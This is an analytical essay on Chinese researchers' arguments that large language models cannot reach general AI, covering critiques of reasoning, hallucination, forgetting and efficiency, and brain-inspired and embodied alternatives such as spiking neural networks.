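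Zhu told Xiaojing that a bubble forms when investors count the future value of an immature technology too early and too generously. He sees this in successive fashions, from face recognition and the metaverse to the "war of a hundred models" and now humanoid robots. He says bubbles waste money, draw people into the wrong work, and reduce support for research that needs five or ten years, though he allows that they also do some good by funding infrastructure and attracting talent.

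Some of this is persuasive as a description of the industry, and share prices had been falling since June. But it doesn't support the claim that large models are a dead end, because investors can overpay for a technology that works. Falling share prices show that investors have changed their minds about profits, which is not evidence that a transformer cannot reason about causes. Zhu himself compares the AI boom with the internet bubble, which ruined many companies when it burst, yet the internet went on to do most of what its promoters had promised.

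Zhu's other main criticism is that China works on questions set by America. "The United States proposes concepts; we explain them," he said, according to Guangming Online. He accused Chinese conferences of inviting American experts to repeat ideas that had already reached China from America. A common Chinese complaint about foreign "strangleholds" on technology uses a phrase that literally means gripping the neck. Zhu said the problem is in the head rather than the neck.

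Zhu wants China to find its own way to AGI, a message the Beijing News put in the headline of its 2026 report, *直击WAIC｜朱松纯：中国要走出一条自主AGI发展之路*. The message also suits a government keen on self-reliance. He may well be right that imitation has left too few Chinese groups working on other approaches. A country that funds only one approach will be badly placed if it fails, which is a reason to fund several. But where the scaling hypothesis comes from has no bearing on whether it is true.

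Asked in the interview whether large models could be valuable in industry without leading to AGI, Zhu replied that these were of course two different matters. He accepted that the models had made progress in generating language, holding conversations and using tools, and that they were useful for chat, content and help with programming. But he denied that this usefulness makes them AGI, or shows that further scaling would.

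The concession makes his position more reasonable than "dead end" suggests, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim in his speech that AI has not yet reached large-scale industrial use. By the time he spoke, software companies relied on models for a good deal of their code.

### The industry's reply

In Xiaojing's summary of the companies' answer, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic continue to invest heavily in large models because they think there is still much to gain from better architectures, stronger reasoning and combining text with images and other data. Xiaojing also reports that leading Chinese companies generally say large models are not the end point of AGI, but regard them as the most efficient tool available and the best route to commercial products, and don't want to give up the lead they have built.

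Neither version includes the view that Zhu attacks most often, that size alone is enough. The American companies expect to change the architecture as they go, and the Chinese ones agree with him that something more will be needed. But they reject his advice to start with a different approach, and his has produced fewer results than theirs. Xiaojing remarks that both sides also have interests to protect.

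Millions of people use the companies' systems for work that the developers never specifically planned for. Zhu can point to an agent in a simulated town, ratings from his own team, robots that have won an event at the World Humanoid Robot Games, and a social simulator that the authorities in part of Wuhan use for traffic and policy planning. These are serious pieces of engineering, but none of them shows one system coping with a comparable range of unfamiliar tasks.

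Large models have had far more investment than any rival approach, so it would be unfair to blame Zhu's unimpressive results entirely on his theory. Transformers might also have looked unimpressive on a single institute's budget. But his theory predicts that the right architecture should achieve a lot with little data, so a lack of resources should hurt his approach less than it would hurt large models.

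An outside group could test this fairly by giving TongTong and an agent based on a current large model the same household and social tasks, chosen by neither side. Xiaojing notes that TongTong has yet to become a viable business and asks whether Zhu's approach shows foresight or is an academic bet that still awaits proof; on the evidence so far, it is the latter.

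## Failures of reasoning, reliability and efficiency that Chinese researchers report

Other Chinese critics of large models rely less than Zhu on a theory of intelligence and instead list things the models do badly. These lists are easier to check than an argument about architecture, but they go out of date faster, and many of the complaints date from 2023 and 2024.

Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, gave the fullest list of problems in April 2024: he said that large models use too much data and computing power, lose old skills when trained on new ones, reason poorly, and can't identify when or why they are wrong. That June, Tsinghua's Zhang Yaqin named three problems: low computational efficiency, no true understanding of the physical world, and "boundary issues" (边界问题). Harry Shum, formerly of Microsoft, had complained in March that AI researchers have no clear understanding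 of the nature of intelligence.

Hannas and colleagues, who collected these statements, take Zhang's "boundary issues" to mean tokenization, or splitting text into tokens, which is harder in Chinese than in English because written Chinese has no spaces between words. But that would be a narrow technical complaint beside two very broad ones, so Zhang may have meant the boundary of what a model knows. In that case, he and Zheng were making the same point.

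Mei Hong, a software engineer at Peking University, is an academician and a former president of the China Computer Federation. He thinks present large models cannot lead to AGI because of the underlying logic of how they work, according to an undated remark in a profile that Peking University's alumni in Shanghai published in October 2026. This sounds like the dead-end claim. Li Guojie, a computer scientist and engineering academician, thinks that Transformers alone will hardly produce true AGI, which is compatible with the component claim. The 21st Century Business Herald reported his view in one sentence on 11 July 2026, without his reasons.

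### Weak logic

In *Large Language Models Are In-Context Semantic Reasoners Rather than Symbolic Reasoners* (2023), Tang Xiaojuan, Song-Chun Zhu and colleagues tested whether a model applies the rules in a problem or relies on what it already knows about the words. They gave models the same logic problems with and without familiar words.

An item of this kind might state that Ann is Bob's parent, that Bob is Carl's parent, and that a parent's parent is a grandparent. The model must decide whether Ann is Carl's grandparent. The version in symbols looks like this:

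- r1(Ann, Bob)
- r1(Bob, Carl)
- If r1(x, y) and r1(y, z), then r2(x, z).
- True or false: r2(Ann, Carl)

The answer is "true" both times, and for the same reason. A simple rule-based program would solve both versions equally easily.

The main models in the test, ChatGPT and GPT-4, did not. On true-or-false questions like this one, where guessing gets half right, GPT-4 scored roughly ten percentage points lower with symbols. The gap was much wider for induction, in which the model is given only the facts and has to work out the rule. GPT-4 succeeded at induction about half the time with familiar words and less than a tenth of the time with symbols. Tang and colleagues concluded that the models relied mostly on the meanings of words.

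People also rely on meaning when they reason. In a card puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, most people fail when the cards show letters and numbers, but most succeed when the same puzzle is about who is old enough to drink beer. The experiment therefore found a real weakness, but people share it to some degree.

Xu Fangzhi and colleagues ran broader tests in *Are Large Language Models Really Good Logical Reasoners?* (2023). They tested two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT, and Google's Bard on fifteen existing sets of logic problems. They also wrote 3,000 new problems with neutral content, so that a model couldn't answer from general knowledge. The models again did worst on induction. The researchers also graded the models' explanations, and found that some right answers came with wrong or incomplete reasoning.

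Hannas and colleagues cite both papers. They picked 24 Chinese papers, from 63 they had reviewed, as examples of research on the problems of large models. The list is good evidence that Chinese researchers were studying these defects, but it can't show how common the defects were.

In 2026 AI systems did some very difficult logical work. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) reports that the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and that the company had a version of the proof in Lean a day later. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Its checker rejects any step that doesn't follow by rule, so a chain of word associations that only looked like logic would not pass.

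Another result concerned 3-SAT, a purely symbolic problem that asks whether any assignment of true or false to a set of variables satisfies a long list of conditions, each involving three variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the work needed to solve it must grow exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

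Mei argued that such things could not happen. He describes a large language model as a knowledge base made by compressing existing text, and says that on the current technical path it can't create something from nothing or do anything beyond human expectations. But compressing text can mean finding the rules behind it, and those rules apply to cases the text never mentioned. Anyone who has learned to add can do a sum that nobody has written down before. Mathematics is an extreme case, since the axioms fit on a page and most of what follows from them is unknown. The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis also went against human expectations, since so many computer scientists had assumed the hypothesis that a large body of results depended on it.

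A more cautious critic could say that a proof shows a system at its best, after many attempts, and that companies publish the successes. Mei warned in November 2024 that "isolated successes are exaggerated and generalized without regard to context", as translated by Fu (2025) in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*. By late 2026 the successes ranged over analysis, algebra, geometry and the theory of computation, so they were no longer isolated. But a system that can prove a deep theorem may still make a simple mistake about a train timetable, and the proofs don't show how often it gets ordinary questions wrong.

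Mathematics also has a written tradition for models to learn from. Hannas and colleagues expected models to struggle more with unfamiliar puzzles, and cited the ARC set, on which people averaged 80% and the best AI systems about 30%. The ARC Prize Foundation released a harder successor, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It puts a system into small game-like worlds without instructions, where it has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People could solve every world, while the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

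That tests induction from a few observations without familiar words, a task GPT-4 failed in 2023. "Weak logic" is no longer a fair description of what these systems can do, although the result is still 30% short of full marks and developers had eight months to prepare for this style of puzzle.

### Losing the thread in long texts

*LooGLE* (Li Jiaqi and colleagues, 2023) examines a related weakness. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once, and in 2023 many models had to cut long documents short. LooGLE's 776 documents, which include research papers, encyclopedia articles and film scripts, average over 24,000 tokens. They all date from after 2022, so that they were less likely to be in models' training data.

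Some of the roughly 6,000 questions can be answered from one passage. People wrote more than 1,100 others by hand, and these require evidence from distant parts of a text. A model might have to put events from across a script in order or calculate a figure from numbers in different chapters. The researchers tested eight systems, including GPT-4 with two context window sizes, GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and the Chinese model ChatGLM2. The systems did well on questions about one passage and poorly on those with scattered evidence. Techniques for lengthening the context window made little difference to how well they understood the text.

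The limit on text length has largely gone. In 2024 Google offered a context window of a million tokens, about 40 times the length of the average LooGLE document. The difficulty of combining scattered evidence proved harder to fix. Members of the same team tested models again in *LooGLE v2* (2025), using real legal, financial, gaming and programming texts of up to two million tokens, and the best model scored 59.2%. They concluded that models could use much less text than their windows allowed. Models have since improved at so much else that 59.2% is best read as a lower bound for the best score in late 2026.

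### Invented facts

Researchers say a model hallucinates when it states something false as if it were true. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (2023), by Zhang Yue and colleagues, surveys research mostly on ChatGPT and models of its generation. It sorts hallucinations by whether they contradict what the user gave the model, what the model wrote earlier, or established facts. In one of its examples, a model asked who the mother of Afonso II of Portugal was named Urraca of Castile, who was his wife.

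That mistake arises because the names Afonso and Urraca occur together in many texts, which makes the wrong answer a likely continuation. Hannas and colleagues add that a neural network, unlike a brain, doesn't store facts separately from its guesses about what would fit between them. Zhang Yue and colleagues trace other errors to false statements in the training text, to later training that pushes a model to answer beyond its knowledge, and to the model building on its own earlier mistakes.

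Mei makes much the same point about new ideas. He says a model can combine elements of its training text in new ways but doesn't know what the combinations mean, so human experts have to check whether the result is knowledge or hallucination.

In mathematics, a program such as Lean can now do that checking. It accepts or rejects each proof a model proposes, so a hallucinated step wastes only some computing time. Good tests can check computer code in the same way. No such program exists for a legal opinion or a medical history, and a search engine can only find what other people have written. So Mei's point still holds for most work, but no longer for mathematics, where AI has made its most striking discoveries.

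### Not knowing when an answer is wrong

Zheng's complaint that models don't detect their own errors is more serious than the complaint that they make errors, because a model that made mistakes but flagged its doubtful answers would be much easier to work with.

It was well founded when he made it. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang Jie and colleagues had GPT-4 answer school mathematics problems, then asked it to review its answers and correct any mistakes, without telling it whether there were any. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds of review, because it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Hannas and colleagues also cite a 2024 Nature article, *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, which found that newer models gave plausible wrong answers to hard questions that older models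 had often avoided.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) attributed hallucination to the way tests are scored. If a test gives one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model that guesses correctly with probability p scores p points on average, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, guessing scores p − (1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above one half. Most tests used the first rule, and developers trained their models to do well on them.

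The company compared two of its smaller models on short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model answered slightly fewer questions correctly, so it would rank second on accuracy alone, but it gave wrong answers only about a third as often. Training can therefore improve how well a model declines questions it would get wrong, and Zheng was describing a tendency of the models of his day more than a fixed property of the technology.

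Of Zheng's complaints about reliability, this one has held up best. The problem was still common a year and a half after he spoke. In November 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis published AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 questions that deducts a point for each wrong answer. Only three models scored above zero, so all the others gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. The questions were deliberately hard, and the models are now a year old. But the mathematics results of 2026 don't bear on this complaint, because the models relied on the proof checker to catch their errors.

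### Forgetting old skills

"Catastrophic forgetting" results from how models are trained. The training program adjusts whichever parameters will lower the penalty on the current text. If that text is all about law, the penalty doesn't reflect any harm to the model's abilities in chemistry or polite conversation, which depend on the same parameters, so those abilities decay.

In *Adapting Large Language Models to Domains via Reading Comprehension* (2023), Cheng Daixuan and colleagues continued training a language model on raw texts from biomedicine, finance and law. The model picked up knowledge of each field, but its ability to answer questions dropped sharply. To address this, they turned the raw texts into reading exercises, with questions and answers after each passage, so that the model practised answering while it learned.

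Other researchers train a small number of added or selected parameters and freeze the rest. Ding Ning and colleagues surveyed these methods in *Parameter-efficient Fine-tuning of Large-scale Pre-trained Language Models* (2023). Freezing parameters preserves what they store, but a small addition can hold only a limited amount of new information. Zhang Tielin and Xu Bo looked to the brain for a different learning rule.

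Companies have mostly avoided the problem by putting notes, files and search results in a model's context window instead of teaching it anything permanently while it works. A system that scores 70% on ARC-AGI-3 has clearly learned something during each game, but what it learned stays in the context window, and its parameters do not change. This approach may be enough for many jobs.

Few tests run long enough to show whether it would suffice for general AI. A fair test would have a system learn an unfamiliar job over several months and check both the new skill and a range of old ones every few weeks. Until a system passes a test like that, Zheng's criticism stands, although forgetting has turned out to be less of an obstacle than he implied because a great deal of useful work needs no permanent learning.

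### Data, power and money

Zheng Zhiming, a mathematician at Beihang University, and Zhang Yaqin both complained of inefficiency, and the DeepMind team's scaling law supports them. Zheng wrote in 2025 that because the performance of large models follows a power law, the computing power and money they need rise exponentially. Under the fitted formula, a developer needs 2^(1/0.34), or about 7.7, times as many parameters to halve the part of the error that depends on model size. Halving the part that depends on the amount of training text takes 2^(1/0.28), or about 11.9, times as many tokens. Halving both parts takes about 91 times as much computation, and halving both three times in a row takes about 760,000 times as much.

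Shu Yong, an artist who sits on the national committee of the CPPCC, wrote in the Guangxi Daily in August 2026 that 300 times as much data improves a model's performance by only a single-digit percentage, and asked whether large language models had entered a dead end. He gave no source, but the formula gives a similar figure for prediction error. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, 300 times the text would lower the loss from 1.94 to 1.81, about 7%. As with the earlier 5% figure, average loss is a poor guide to what a model can do, so the number doesn't support the suggestion that large language models have entered a dead end.

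A human brain runs on about 20 watts, which adds up to about 3.5 megawatt-hours over its first twenty years. David Patterson and colleagues (2021) estimated that training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours, about 370 times as much, and later models took far more. But a company trains a model once and then runs millions of copies, while every human has to be educated separately.

The number of parameters needed for a given level of ability has also been falling quickly. Shu reports that Liu Zhiyuan's team at Tsinghua compared dozens of leading models and found that ability per parameter doubles about every 100 days. At that rate, a model built a year later needs about one-thirteenth of the parameters to do equally well, so a model with fewer than 6 billion parameters could match one with 70 billion. Smaller models are cheaper to run, but they don't necessarily learn from less data, because developers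 often get a small model to perform well by training it for longer or on the output of a larger one.

Data is the tighter limit. Yicai Global's *How Far Are We From Artificial Superintelligence?*, an August 2026 opinion piece by Yang Yanqing of ShanghaiTech University and the commentator An Xu, warns that the largest models are growing faster than the stock of good human writing, and that usable text could run out within years. Model-generated text can fill the gap, but errors build up if nobody checks it against the real world. Checking is again easier in mathematics and programming, where a program can check any amount of generated material.

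The complaint about efficiency is therefore true, and it matters more in China than in the United States. Zheng Zhiming calls computing power a prominent bottleneck for Chinese models and praises DeepSeek for reducing their dependence on foreign hardware. But, like Zhu's objection to big data, the complaint is about cost. It would rule out large models as a route to general AI only if that route cost more than anyone could pay, and none of these critics has estimated the total cost.

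Mei gave more practical advice, about cost, at a big-data conference in Guiyang in August 2026. He said that for many specific jobs a small model built to recognise one kind of thing works better than a large one, and that nobody needs an ox-cleaver to kill a chicken. He may be right about that and still be wrong about AGI, since specialised models usually beat general ones at their own task.

### No theory of intelligence

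Shum regrets that the field lacks a clear understanding of the nature of intelligence. He is right, and unlike the other complaints, this one could not be resolved by any test result. Engineers have often built things before anyone could explain them. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for more than a century before physicists worked out the laws of heat that govern them.

He also endorses a view he attributes to the American critic Gary Marcus, that the current technical route won't bring real intelligence however ChatGPT develops. This is hard to reconcile with his previous statement. If nobody understands what intelligence is, nobody can say which routes won't reach it, so the lack of a theory is a good reason to doubt any confident forecast, including the forecast that large models will fail.

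Two other complaints are also hard to test. Zhang Yaqin says that models don't "truly" understand the physical world, and Mei said in April 2025 that AI based on deep learning was still far from "true" cognitive intelligence because it had not left the framework of probability and statistics. A tester can measure whether a model correctly predicts where a ball will land, but a critic can always say that a model that passes doesn't truly understand. Mei's remark about statistics describes how the models work, so it would remain accurate however capable they became.

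He is more convincing when, as a software engineer, he calls the models' opacity their greatest weakness. Engineers who don't know why a system works can't predict when it will fail. That is a strong reason to keep such systems out of critical jobs until someone can inspect them, but it doesn't limit how capable they can become.

### What the newer systems add

The models that Zheng, Zhang and Shum criticised in early 2024 learned mainly by predicting text, with some further training to make them helpful. The systems of late 2026 also learn from reinforcement learning on a very large scale, write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, run programs, and try many approaches to a hard problem. A critic can reasonably reply that these additions, rather than larger models, overcame the old limits. If so, the record of 2026 would support the component claim and count against the sufficiency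 claim.

OpenAI's results on ARC-AGI-3 give this some support. The same model scored 70.3% with the standard surrounding software and 100% with software adapted for OpenAI's models. Search alone doesn't explain the successes, however. In July 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao discussed a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, that someone had found with Anthropic's model Fable. He noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that it was extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. The model must therefore have guided the search.

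In 2024, Zhang Yaqin proposed combining large generative models with "first principles" of the physical world, exact models of real things, and knowledge graphs, which store facts as explicit links between named items. Pairing a language model with Lean partly resembles this, since an exact system of rules corrects a probabilistic one. But Lean only checks the model's output, and the companies did not get their proofs by building in hand-made knowledge of the kind a knowledge graph stores.

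Reinforcement learning may not count as an addition to scaling, since it changes the parameters of the same network, usually still a transformer, and its results improve with more computation, as those of the first stage do. Someone who believes in scale could say that developers are still scaling, but at more stages. The claim that scaling is enough then survives, but it is vaguer than the one people argued about in 2023, when scaling meant more parameters and more text. Nobody has shown the original claim to be true, and the leading companies have stopped relying on it.

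Even some people who helped build the newer systems doubt that these systems have everything general AI needs. Jerry Tworek was among the strongest believers in reinforcement learning at OpenAI, and thought that using it on a large scale was the last thing large models needed to reach AGI. *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site 机器之心, reports that he now thinks it has not brought AGI. He has left OpenAI to work on the next architecture, so he benefits from saying that the present one falls short, but he also knows the present one better than almost any of its critics.

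## Whether general AI needs a body or a brain-like design

Chinese researchers who think general AI needs more than today's large models often call for a system that acts in a world and learns from the results, or for one whose inner workings resemble a brain's. The two proposals often appear together, since every known brain has a body, but a system can have one feature without the other. For example, a transformer that runs a robot arm isn't designed like a brain, and a network of artificial neurons that fire like real ones needs no body if it only sorts photographs. When CSET sorted 850 Chinese papers on advanced AI by topic in 2023, it listed embodiment and brain-inspired AI separately, and only 12% of the papers fell under more than one of its dozen headings.

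A body or a brain-like design might help a machine become more capable even if neither is necessary for general intelligence. Chinese researchers make a good case that each would help, but a much weaker case that general AI is impossible without it.

### Huang Tiejun's three routes

In June 2023 Huang Tiejun, then the head of BAAI, named three routes to general AI, according to a summary by Hannas and colleagues. The first is "information models", including large language models, which learn from big data with a lot of computing power. The second is "embodied models", which learn through reinforcement learning, by trying things in an environment. The third is brain emulation.

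Huang described large language models as "static emergence based on big data". Emergence here means the appearance of abilities that nobody programmed. It is static because the training text exists before training starts, and the model can't change it. An embodied system gains new abilities by interacting with its environment, so it partly makes its own data. For example, a robot that breaks an egg learns how hard is too hard for its own grip, which it could not have learned from a book. Huang attributed brain-inspired intelligence to "complex dynamics", presumably the constantly changing activity of neurons that feed signals back to each other.

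He expects general AI to combine all three routes. At the World AI Conference in July 2024, he said systems need to take in several kinds of sensory information in real time. Tang Jie, who builds large models, also wants them to be embodied.

Huang's contrast fitted the models of June 2023 better than it fits those of late 2026. The newer models also go through large-scale reinforcement learning, so under his classification much of their skill in mathematics and programming came from the second route. He was right that static data would not be enough for the companies' purposes. But the environment the companies added was software, so the models still have no body.

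Some uses of "embodied" are even looser. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) traces Wuhan's social simulator to Song-Chun Zhu's view that genuine AGI requires embodiment. The simulator's builders combine data on individuals, groups and public services. In March 2025 Chen Shuo, who heads a laboratory at BIGAI, said it models a virtual society of millions of people. The hope is that contact with a real city will make the AI more intelligent as it works. But a system that receives records of what people did is still learning from data, even if the data are more recent than web pages. It would be interacting, in Huang's sense, only if its advice changed something in Wuhan and it then learned from the result.

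### The case for copying the brain

The best-known Chinese argument for brain-like AI is a November 2023 editorial, *Large language models and brain-inspired general intelligence*, by Xu Bo, the director of the Institute of Automation, and the neuroscientist Pu Muming, who publishes in English as Mu-ming Poo. It is more favorable to large models than its reputation suggests. Xu and Poo (2023) write that the models "point to a feasible approach for developing AGI" and that nobody has yet found an upper limit to their abilities. They treat large models as one component of general AI and expect them to grow into "large embodiment models" that work with robots and learn from their surroundings.

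Their main complaint is about energy, particularly the energy needed to run a model after training. They quote estimates of about $1.7 million to train ChatGPT and 0.177 cents to process 1,000 tokens. At those prices, running costs overtake the training cost after about 960 million requests of 1,000 tokens each, which a popular service can reach quickly. They also cite an estimate that ChatGPT would need more than 4 million Nvidia A100 chips to take over Google's searches alone. They contrast this with the brain, which has 86 billion neurons and needs only 20 watts.

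Xu and Poo attribute the brain's efficiency to its wiring and its way of learning. A brain has many types of neuron, which connect selectively and form distinct modules, while engineers have mostly enlarged artificial networks by adding more of the same units. They propose using learning rules from biology to improve or even replace backpropagation, and they expect these rules to make large language models "more efficient and flexible".

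In the abstract of a December 2025 lecture, *脑科学与类脑人工智能* ("Brain science and brain-inspired AI"), Poo gave a longer list of brain features to copy: varied neuron types, selective feedback and sideways links, wiring that changes with activity, ways to consolidate and erase memories, and a modular layout. He also mentions in passing, as something already under way, that AI "approaches human-level intelligence", which suggests he does not consider it a dead end.

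Li Wu, who directs a state laboratory for cognitive neuroscience at Beijing Normal University, said at a conference in Wuhan in July 2024 that present neural networks are relatively specialised and don't work the way the human brain does. He added that people who only expand parameters from billions to hundreds of billions will not achieve "true intelligence". The word "only" means he was rejecting the claim that scale is enough by itself, and few developers would now disagree with him about that. His comparison with the brain needs more support, because a network's differences from a brain are a reason to expect it to fail only if nothing but a brain can be intelligent.

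Zeng Yi comes closest to saying that general AI needs a brain-like design. In October 2022 his team at the Institute of Automation said it believed that "only by mirroring the structure of the human brain", along with the mechanisms of natural evolution, could people achieve AI that is truly meaningful and beneficial to humans. The statement came out a month before ChatGPT, so it can't be a judgement on what followed. It is also about which AI would be good for people, so someone could agree with it and still expect, perhaps with alarm, that a machine unlike the brain will become generally capable.

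Feng Jianfeng, who heads Fudan University's institute for brain-inspired intelligence, bases his objection on AI's lack of initiative. In September 2025, the Shanghai paper Xinmin Evening News quoted him as having said that AI is still only a machine, because people gave it every ability it has, and that understanding more about the brain will soon let AI "think for itself". Reinforcement learning counts against his claim about AI's abilities, since it lets a system find methods that its developers never showed it.

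The brain camp has a better argument than any of these, which is that neuroscience has already given AI useful ideas and there is no reason to think it has run out of them. Hannas and colleagues point out that deep learning's layers came from how the brain processes the senses, and that reinforcement learning was modelled on how the brain learns from rewards. Engineers combined the two to build AlphaGo, the first neural network to beat human champions at the board game Go. But they took only general principles from neuroscience and left out most of the biology.

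### How a spiking neuron works

The part of the biology that Xu, Poo and Zeng most want to put back is the spike, the brief electrical pulse with which one neuron signals to another. A spiking neural network is a network of simulated neurons that communicate in this way. Most researchers use a simplified model called the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, whose equation *A Parallel Spiking Neural Network Based on Adaptive Lateral Inhibition Mechanism*, a paper on object recognition, gives as:

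I(t) = C · dV/dt + V/R

V is the voltage across the neuron's outer membrane, measured here from its resting level. I(t) is the current arriving from other neurons at time t. C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and R is its resistance to charge leaking out. With τ = R × C, the equation becomes:

τ · dV/dt = −V + R · I(t)

Incoming current raises the voltage, and the −V term makes it decay. With no input, the voltage falls to 37% of its starting value after one time constant, τ. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and the voltage resets.

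Suppose τ is 20 milliseconds, the threshold is 15 millivolts, and each incoming spike raises the voltage by 6 millivolts at once. Three spikes arrive, either close together or spread out:

| Gap between spikes | After spike 1 | After spike 2 | After spike 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 6.0 mV | 11.4 mV | 16.3 mV | Fires |
| 20 milliseconds | 6.0 mV | 8.2 mV | 9.0 mV | Stays silent |

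In the top row, the voltage keeps about 90% of its value between spikes, so the second spike raises it to 6.0 × 0.905 + 6.0 = 11.4, and the third pushes it over the threshold. In the bottom row, most of each spike's contribution leaks away before the next arrives. Even if spikes kept arriving every 20 milliseconds, the voltage would never rise above 9.5.

An ordinary artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. Three inputs of 6 add up to 18 no matter when each one arrives. *Adapting to time* (2024) notes that the units of transformers differ only in their weights and biases, and that they pass on plain numbers with no information about timing. Transformers can still use word order because engineers add each word's position to the input.

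Spikes can also save energy. A silent neuron sends nothing, so the neurons it connects to have nothing to compute, and when a spike does arrive, they add instead of multiplying. Xu and Poo want to run such networks on neuromorphic chips, which keep memory and processing in the same place and work only when a spike arrives. Most of the saving can disappear on an ordinary graphics chip, which is built to do huge numbers of multiplications at once.

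### Learning without backpropagation

Spikes make a network harder to train. Backpropagation relies on calculating how a slight change in each weight would alter the output, but when a neuron either fires or doesn't, a slight change usually leaves its output the same. In the example above, increasing each incoming spike's effect from 6.0 to 6.1 millivolts changes nothing, because the neuron still fires once. Reducing it to 5.5 stops the neuron from firing. The slope of the neuron's output is therefore zero nearly everywhere and undefined at the firing threshold.

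Engineers get around this with a method called a surrogate gradient. The network fires real spikes when it runs, but during training the software treats the jump as a smooth curve and computes a slope from that. *Meta-SpikePropamine* describes how this let researchers train spiking networks with gradient methods, after years of relying on slower trial-and-error searches. The method works well, but a network trained this way doesn't learn as a brain does, even though it uses brain-like signals.

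The best-known biological alternative is spike timing-dependent plasticity. If one neuron fires just before another, the connection from the first to the second grows stronger, and if it fires just after, the connection weakens. Poo helped establish this rule in experiments with Bi Guoqiang on cultured neurons. Each connection changes based only on the activity of the two neurons it joins, so no error signal has to be carried back through the whole network. But this also means that the connection gets no information about whether the network's answer was right.

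Researchers at the Institute of Automation tried to supply that missing information in two studies. In *A brain-inspired algorithm that mitigates catastrophic forgetting* (Science Advances, 2023), Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, including Xu and Poo, copied neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that affect many connections at once. Their method uses a signal about the expected result to set the level of a simulated neuromodulator at selected connections, and that level determines how strongly each connection grows or shrinks. On five tasks in which a network learns new categories one after another, their network forgot markedly less than networks with standard training and needed less computation. It forgot less because it changed few connections and so overwrote fewer old memories.

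The other study, *Brain-inspired neural circuit evolution for spiking neural networks* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), concerns the shape of the network. It appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, with Zeng Yi as senior author. The researchers complain that most spiking networks borrow their layout from ordinary deep learning, in which signals run only forward. They added neurons that suppress others and connections that run backward, then let timing-dependent plasticity evolve four kinds of small circuit, such as one in which a neuron quiets its neighbours. The weights changed according to both this local rule and a global error signal.

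The evolved networks set records on four test datasets, including CIFAR10, which has 60,000 tiny pictures in ten categories, and a set of hand-gesture recordings. These must be records for spiking networks, since ordinary networks had already passed 99% on CIFAR10. The evolved networks also did well on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories of photograph, and performed about as well as ordinary networks in reinforcement learning.

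Matching ordinary networks is an achievement for a method that has received far less research. But it shows only that brain-like circuits can do the same job, not that the job requires them. Neither study tested language, long-range planning or anything else at issue in debates about general AI.

### Brain-inspired models at a larger scale

Work on biological learning has continued since. In December 2025, CEBSIT's *New Brain-Inspired Learning Framework* (2025) reported that a team from Poo's centre and the Institute of Automation had trained networks without backpropagation or even a loss function. A separate "top-down" network determines what to change in the main one. Another team built a spiking network that learned perception, then movement, then interaction, while the software removed connections the network no longer needed. According to Science China Press' *Let AI grow like the brain*,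 the network kept its earlier skills as it shrank, without the usual methods of freezing weights or replaying old examples. This is the kind of result needed to address Zheng Qinghua's complaint about forgetting, though again the tasks were small.

The Institute of Automation has also tried using spikes in large language models. In September 2025 a team that included Xu released SpikingBrain, in versions with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. After further training on about 150 billion tokens, a small amount by industry standards, the models did about as well as comparable open transformers. Given an input of 4 million tokens, the smaller model produced the first token of its answer over 100 times faster than a comparable transformer.

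SpikingBrain is the most relevant result for Xu and Poo's programme, and it supports the modest version of it. It suggests that brain-like parts can help a large model run with less computation, as Xu and Poo said in 2023. The team converted one of Alibaba's Qwen models, a transformer that had already learned language through ordinary training, and continued training it by gradient methods. Much of the speed came from a more efficient kind of attention, which does not require spikes. The result does not support the idea that large models were the wrong starting point.

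### Robots, and Poo's five-year forecast

In *Mu-ming Poo*, a 2025 interview in Liberation Daily, Poo predicted that large language models and brain-inspired AI would converge within five years as the humanoid robot industry takes off, according to the summary accompanying CSET's translation. He praised DeepSeek's R1 model for matching the leading American model at far lower cost, but said it was not a breakthrough on the level of backpropagation or the transformer.

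The link with robots makes sense because an efficient, fast-reacting network would be most useful in a machine that runs on a battery and has to respond quickly to its surroundings. A chatbot can draw its power from a data centre. The forecast is hard to judge because "converge" could mean anything from a few spiking layers in a language model, which SpikingBrain arguably had within months, to a new kind of machine. Poo also had a stake in the question. The interviewer had asked whether anyone still needed to study the brain now that large models seemed to surpass it in many respects, and planners were then drawing up the next five years of China's national brain project.

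Robots may not be ready on his timetable. Yicai Global's *Embodied AI Lags LLMs by at Least Five Years, Experts Say* (2026) reports on that August's World Robot Conference in Beijing. The five-year figure comes from one speaker, Zhang Jianzhong, chief executive of the chip designer Moore Threads, and refers to the foundation models that control robots. He said most of these models have around 7 billion parameters and many teams train them on a few dozen graphics chips, whereas language models reached 100 billion parameters years ago.

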